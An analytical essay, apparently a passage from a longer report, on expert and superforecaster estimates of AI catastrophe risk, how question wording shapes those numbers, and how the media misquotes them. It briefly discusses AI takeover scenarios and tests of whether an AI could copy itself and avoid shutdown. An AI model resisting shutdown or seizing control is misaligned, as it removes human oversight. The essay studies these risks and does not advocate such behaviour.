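Grace and colleagues warn that survey respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and the warning looks justified. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, the median estimate was about 2054. But in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

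Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% preferred slower progress and 38% faster. Opinion may well have shifted, but AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, not whether they supported a slowdown.

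### A tournament and a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more careful estimates than people give in a questionnaire. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in domains such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, as Hadshar describes. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%.

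The two groups' estimates were proportionally closer for less extreme disasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the figures for all causes combined in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Experts gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, six times the superforecasters' 1%. They gave a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years a 20% chance, about twice the superforecasters' 9%.

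The institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and is due to run for three years. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in their opinions. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 that they had first answered nine months earlier. On average, both groups now expected a larger impact.

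Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

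| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom row is the estimated chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity this century if progress is rapid. To get an overall forecast, a reader has to combine it with a view on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would arrive at about 6%. The 10% also doesn't show that experts have become more worried since the tournament, because the tournament's 3% was for extinction and did not assume rapid progress.

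The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### How the question changes the answer

Respondents to AI Impacts' extinction questions gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction caused by our inability to control AI, but 5% to extinction caused by future AI advances in general. The first event is one way the second could happen, so it can't be the more probable of the two.

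Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The doubled median exaggerates the difference between the answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, and just over half of the 661 people who saw the question about control answered 10% or more. If ten of those had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. But the means differ in the same direction, by about 3 percentage points in 2023, which is unlikely to be chance with samples this large. Respondents seem to have found the disaster more likely when the question named a way it could happen.

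Adding a deadline changed the mean estimate surprisingly little, from 16.2% with no time limit to 14.4% for the next 100 years. Either researchers think almost all of the danger falls within those 100 years, or many of them reported a general level of worry and paid little attention to the date.

The same respondents gave lower numbers when they had to divide 100% among possible outcomes. Earlier in the survey, almost everyone had assumed that machines would one day outperform humans at every task and had spread their probability over outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, compared with about 17% across all three versions of the direct questions about extinction and disempowerment. Some people may not count every kind of disempowerment as extremely bad, but that seems unlikely to account for nearly half of the risk.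 More likely, people give a disaster less probability when they have to consider the alternatives.

Answers about timing are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely it was that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The even-odds date was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. The researchers don't know which is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and arrived at 2047.

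Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their even-odds date was 2116. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, but the two answers are 69 years apart. People in the occupations group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles to automating them. Part of the precision in such dates also comes from the analysts. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment.

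The largest known effect of how these questions are asked comes from the tournament's organizers, who also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. In a follow-up, the organizers showed people the odds of some rare events and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Estimates for AI fell by a similar factor.

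The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Either could have a large effect. A person who thinks in percentages may regard 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while someone who has just read about one-in-a-million events will consider much smaller numbers. The low answer isn't necessarily more accurate, since the examples could have pulled people too far down. Most of these people probably had no particular probability in mind until someone asked for one.

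It is less clear how far this applies to specialists. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the experts' high estimates might also be an artifact of percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the team had thought a lot about framing when designing the tournament. Grace and colleagues point out that the AI researchers who had thought most about the risks gave higher numbers, and they doubt that a few examples of rare events would greatly reduce those numbers. Both replies are reasonable, but neither substitutes for running the same experiment on experts.

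Even the people who write survey questions can misreport what the answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had misreported one question. Panelists had predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the report presented their answers as ordinary forecasts of that progress.

A headline can also leave out the condition attached to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. But that date assumes that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that such AI exists, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would give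 such AI only a 40% chance of existing by 2050.

Precise definitions solve some of these problems and create others. In the same round as the catastrophe questions, panelists gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Many people who read "a major government restricts an AI model" would have thought the predicted event had happened.

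### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

The tournament participants' views had barely converged after four months of discussion, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up a smaller project to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

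The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years and left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently ruled a large and prosperous human population would not count, though AI Impacts' respondents might well have called it disempowerment.

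The participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks, online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

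The project ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so they weren't misunderstanding each other. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

They disagreed much more about what would follow, and when. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A 250-fold disagreement in their risk estimates almost disappeared when the institute extended the deadline to a thousand years and asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The skeptics gave these outcomes a 30% chance, and the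 concerned group gave them 40%. Many skeptics considered their own figures alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best they found was whether METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change was small because the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely, even though it would persuade them if it happened. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

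The institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of other species after humans arrived and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

### The record so far

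By 2025 the institute could score shorter-term forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they had given to what happened. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

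| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The groups' typical forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030 had been nearly the same, but the experts had given unusually fast progress a higher probability. The four results aren't independent tests, because better language models raised all of them, just as one polling error affected several midwestern states in 2016. Multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but if they amount to a single test, the odds are only about 2 or 4 to 1.

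The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. In 2024 machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The specialists in each field may have expected more from new technology, which proved correct for AI but not for climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple methods such as assuming no change or extending the current trend.

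AI progress continued to exceed forecasts in 2026. Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

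Todd had also made forecasts for LEAP. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The panel's newer forecasts went out of date almost as quickly. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed on May 11, METR had measured one model at 3.1 hours.

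Todd's list is not a random sample of forecasts, and its misses share a cause. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would continue. Forecasters who expected a return to the older, slower trend were wrong on many questions at once. The comparison is good evidence that forecasters were too slow to accept the new trend, but the missed benchmarks are not all separate failures.

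Todd also mentions that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. They underestimated what AI could do, but not how much it would change the economy in that time.

### From benchmarks to extinction

Most forecasters who expected AI to progress slowly have reason to raise their estimates of the risk, since the panel's median expert considered a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. In the tournament, superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance to the AI results that came true, so they probably underestimated how fast AI would progress when they made their 0.38% estimate for extinction.

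The correction may still be modest. An expert who held the panel's median views and considered slow and rapid progress equally likely would raise their estimate from 6% to 10% on learning for certain that progress would be rapid. The extinction estimates of the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight, and those of the skeptics and the concerned group by a factor of 250. In the smaller project, the skeptics already expected powerful AI by 2100, and neither side considered most measures of AI capability a good test of their disagreement. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster also has to judge whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time, and benchmark scores provide little evidence on those questions.

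The institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of long-term dangers and found correlations close to zero. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated. Participants' accuracy scores were similar and were based on just 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate link.

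A smaller AI disaster would show hardly anything about whether experts or superforecasters are right on extinction, even though it would involve actual harm, unlike a benchmark result. The two groups gave similar chances, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. If it does, the event will favor the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

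AI systems may soon provide far more forecasts to examine. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and thinks the next task is to learn how their performance declines on less ordinary ones. Their forecasts of extinction, like those made by people, can't be scored because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

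More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the result would favor the experts by 9 to 1 on how fast AI advances. It would be much weaker evidence about the danger, because the skeptics of 2023 expected such AI within the century and still put the chance of catastrophe near 0.1%.

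## How AI risk numbers have been quoted, dismissed and used

People usually see an AI risk estimate as a percentage in a talk, a headline or a politician's post, rather than in the full survey or lecture it came from, and often without the deadline or condition attached to it. Some campaigners present researchers' guesses as measurements of the risk, while some critics reject the estimates for reasons that have little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

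### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of new technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to heads of institutions and major media organizations. The first takeaway listed on the center's *All episodes* page is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance "that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI".

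The figure came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which went to about 4,271 researchers and drew 738 responses, some partial. For one question, 162 respondents estimated how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10%, so the claim about half of all AI researchers rests on about 81 people.

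Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment and used the question with the highest median. The median was 5% for the version that didn't mention control and for a broader question about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance. So the slogan had some basis in the survey, but it omitted the respondents who put the risk at zero.

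*Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a television interview in which the presenter, Lester Holt, described the result more carefully. He said that nearly half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Raskin then asked viewers to imagine boarding an airplane when half of the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone, and Holt replied that he would rather be left at the gate.

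The aircraft comparison makes a fair point about how much risk people normally accept, but it is misleading about where the 10% comes from. Aircraft engineers can test parts and count crashes over millions of flights, whereas the AI researchers had no such record. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the researchers' answers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

The physicist Max Tegmark shortened the claim further in Time, writing that half of the researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more. He also left out the loss of control that the question had specified.

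*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes both versions of the claim, calls it a factoid and gives the response rate as 4%. That is about 162 as a share of 4,271, which is the wrong calculation because AI Impacts asked only a random share of its respondents the question about control. The survey's response rate was 17%. The sampling error on 162 answers is about 8 percentage points either way, but a bigger uncertainty is whether the 83% who did not respond would have answered similarly.

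AI Impacts argues, mainly from its larger 2023 survey, that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about that subject "a little" or "very little" gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not skew the median. But it also makes the median less impressive as expert judgment, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same number.

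The survey's organizers defend a more modest use of the figures, which is to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. AI Impacts adds that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know something about it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports further objections to the 2023 survey, including to how it framed its questions about extinction. Some critics also think that the preoccupation with such scenarios distracts people from existing harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This objection would apply even if the estimates were accurate, because it concerns what deserves attention.

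Some mistakes made the risk look smaller. IFLScience reported the 2023 median prediction of 5% as the *mean*, which was about 16%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading a 5% median as meaning that 5% of researchers expect a disaster, which "would be much less alarming".

### Personal estimates

Journalists often quote individual researchers and executives instead of surveys. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed several people's p(doom). The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had given 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Axios noted that people define "doom" differently but did not give each person's definition or time frame, so readers can't tell whether Musk and Hinton agree.

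Hinton's estimates show how much the missing details matter. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives his 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that argues for drastic government action, quotes two other figures. In one quote, Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he said he actually thought the "existential threat" was more than 50%, with no deadline in the quoted sentence. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate.

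Writers can accurately quote Hinton at 10% or at more than 50%, depending on the point they want to make. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark Axios printed beside his figure. Without that remark, a range such as 10% to 20% looks like the result of a calculation.

Amodei's estimate changes from one article to the next. Axios published two versions on the same day. One was a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The other, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which he had told the outlet a year earlier. The website Improve the News presents the 10% to 25% range as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", although things could go really badly without anything close to that happening.

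### One resignation in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's builders earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that the risk from existing models was low (PinkNews, *'More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans'*, 2026).

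The number changed slightly in almost every retelling:

- Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, but Hubinger had given it ten years. If the danger were spread evenly over that time, a 10% chance in ten years would be about a 4% chance in the first four.
- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the deadline out of the headline.
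- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the deadline but turned "more than 10%" into 10%. The summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's sentence did not contain.

Hubinger's wording was part of the problem. A "10% chance that AI could kill all humans" might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is much more likely than its doing so. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger correctly, but under a title that accused Anthropic of having "just threatened to kill billions of people". The title misrepresented a risk estimate as a threat, though people were understandably angry that a company would keep building something its own staff consider so dangerous.

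Coxon also claimed to describe the views of everyone who builds AI. His colleague Samuel Marks did the same, writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that senior employees are generally more worried. Neither cited a survey. About 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The letter shows that concern is widespread, but not how many signatories expect what Coxon described. Coxon and Marks presented a real and common worry as a consensus, as happened with the "half of AI researchers" claim.

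Axios wrote that a 10% p(doom) can be lab shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", while people outside the labs hear it as a safety alarm. It then imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, much as Raskin had done three years earlier. The contrast between insiders and the public is plausible, but it was Axios's own observation, and the article cited no survey of how people understood the number. If researchers do use 10% to mean "we have no idea", readers can't tell it from a real estimate, which is also the problem with the weather service's "equal chances" label.

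### Christiano's "high risk"

In September, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI but gave no probability. He wrote in the same statement that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and "If that happens then most people could die." Axios printed the whole passage, but Chivers and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quoted only "Most people could die". Without the condition, the quote sounds like a forecast of what will happen regardless.

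In November, Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that month, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that neither an ordinary person nor the US president could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die as a result, but he considered a takeover a disaster even if nobody died.

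He said it was hard to put a number on "high", but he has given several estimates for different periods and under different conditions. The September figures come from *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely...* (Dellinger, 2026), and the podcast figures come from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| When he gave it | Period | Condition | Chance of losing control or a takeover |
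|---|---|---|---|
| September | 1 year | None ("all things considered") | 4% |
| September | 3 years | None ("all things considered") | 15% |
| Lectures, November | 3 years | Companies build AI as quickly as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| Podcast, November 16 | 1 year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Podcast, November 16 | 1 year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | "significantly more than" 10% |

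Quoting the coin flip as his overall estimate more than triples the 15% he gave in September. He may have become more pessimistic in between, and he said in Toronto that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action, but he did not say it would still be 50%.

Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), in Forbes Australia, reported the "high risk" sentence without a number or the condition, so a reader could take "high" to mean 15% or 80%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept the condition in the headline and explained in the article that the one-year and three-year figures were separate estimates, which took only a few extra words.

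Constantin (2026) made a subtler change to Christiano's podcast remark. The title, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" into a single figure. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, and his earlier estimate of 4% arguably fits that description too, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Constantin quotes the original words and reports recent developments that had changed Christiano's view, so his estimate probably did rise. But the remark doesn't establish that it more than doubled in two months, as a reader comparing the two headline figures would conclude.

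Christiano's most quoted remark was that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The Newsweek headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), applied this to every reader, though the article opens with the full quotation. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", made a much stronger claim. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% from heart disease, 20% from cancer and 25% from everything else. AI is then the most likely cause of death, but that person still has a 70% chance of dying of something else.

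*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) contains the most serious errors. Its headline comes from a remark by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Shlegeris gave a chance of "maybe 20%" that within a year, AI misalignment would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Wilkins attributes the remark to Christiano, despite citing Dellinger's article, which clearly attributes it to Shlegeris.

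Wilkins also wrote that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's coin flip covered three years and assumed that companies would take the fastest and easiest route, which was close to his worst case. The next day the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал (2026) repeated the misattributed quotation in its own headline.

### Politicians and skeptics

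Politicians used Coxon's warning to support different measures. The Next Web reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to a bill that would create oversight of advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's stock market listing must be paused until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower".

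An investigator could find out whether Anthropic's staff hold these beliefs, or whether the company has evidence of danger that it hid from investors, but could not confirm that the chance of extinction is 10%. Even a 10% chance is not by itself a reason to choose a pause over oversight.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" that people easily get caught up in. He argued that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms. His reasons support a lower estimate, but he did not give one. His department was in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

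Other skeptics suspected a financial motive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market debuts. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Dellinger similarly argues that urgency helps raise money for the nonprofits that employ some of these researchers.

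A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give someone's estimate less weight, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Such a motive also doesn't explain some of the estimates well. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016, before Anthropic existed, and 2022.

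The AI researcher Gary Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Someone who shares that view can reasonably reject Hubinger's estimate, which is for extinction. The view is a weaker reason to reject Christiano's estimate, which is for an AI takeover, because a takeover could leave most people alive.

Skeptics can also point to earlier warnings that failed. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, and the mistake was large because the engineer was certain. That mistake is very weak evidence against someone who gives a 10% chance over ten years.

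More such examples will soon follow as the deadlines in the latest warnings pass. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that humanity "might no longer be in control" of its future in 3 to 12 months. No outcome can refute that, because "might" doesn't specify a probability. Christiano's one-year period ends in November 2027. If it passes without a takeover, people who remember the headline about being "dead or enslaved" in one year will think he was wrong, although he estimated that a safe year was far more likely than not.

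The coin-flip estimate is easier to test, since three safe years would be about twice as probable under a 1% forecast as under a 50% one. But this test works only if companies build AI as quickly as they can, as the estimate assumes. If governments or the companies themselves slow development, the outcome won't show whether the estimate was right, but a reader who saw only "coin flip" and not the condition would still count three safe years as a miss.

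## Ways of stating AI risk, judged against the evidence

Critics of how AI risk numbers circulate disagree about the remedy. Some want to keep extinction probabilities out of policy, while others want to supplement them with new quantities. AI developers already use words such as "low" in their risk reports. A less drastic option is to keep the percentage and say more about what it covers. Hardly anyone has tested these options on AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from elections and the weather.

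### Dropping the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a probability carries no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask to see the evidence. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain that probability. The explanation matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others, as restricting open releases of AI models would.

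"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" describes three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is induction, which relies on similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, and that estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as comparable. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the comparable cases. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

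Deduction relies on a trusted model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves a forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

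Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks, even if a good record might justify trusting one person's judgment over another's. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except when it is below 1%, when they report 1%. Each predicts a different set of events, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

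That figure depends heavily on giving the forecasters different events. If both predicted the same events, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 800 of them would concern events with a true chance below 1%, where the two forecasters differ. A weather service could collect that many. Larger exaggerations can be detected with even fewer forecasts. If someone gives each of thirty independent events a 10% chance and none happens, the chance of that result was only 4% if the forecasts were right. The argument is therefore stronger against a forecaster who says 1% than against one who says 10%. But a good record on rare storms would not show that someone can judge the risk of extinction from AI, so their objection about the lack of similar cases still holds.

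Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress, which is one such reason. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusted the tournament's estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts', but the experts' forecasts of AI progress were closer.

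Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their best example of a number misleading policymakers is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

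The strongest objection is a reader's comment that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. That is also a judgment about an unprecedented event, with no better inductive or deductive basis than the estimates they reject. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if it is high. Even a government that ignores risk estimates acts as if the risk were below a precaution's cost-loss threshold when it declines that precaution.

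The 2016 election also suggests that commentators don't become more careful when they stop using numbers. Stuart Rothenberg gave no probability but was more certain than any of the modelers. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. Most defenders of the numbers also recommend such explanations.

### Belief and Plausibility

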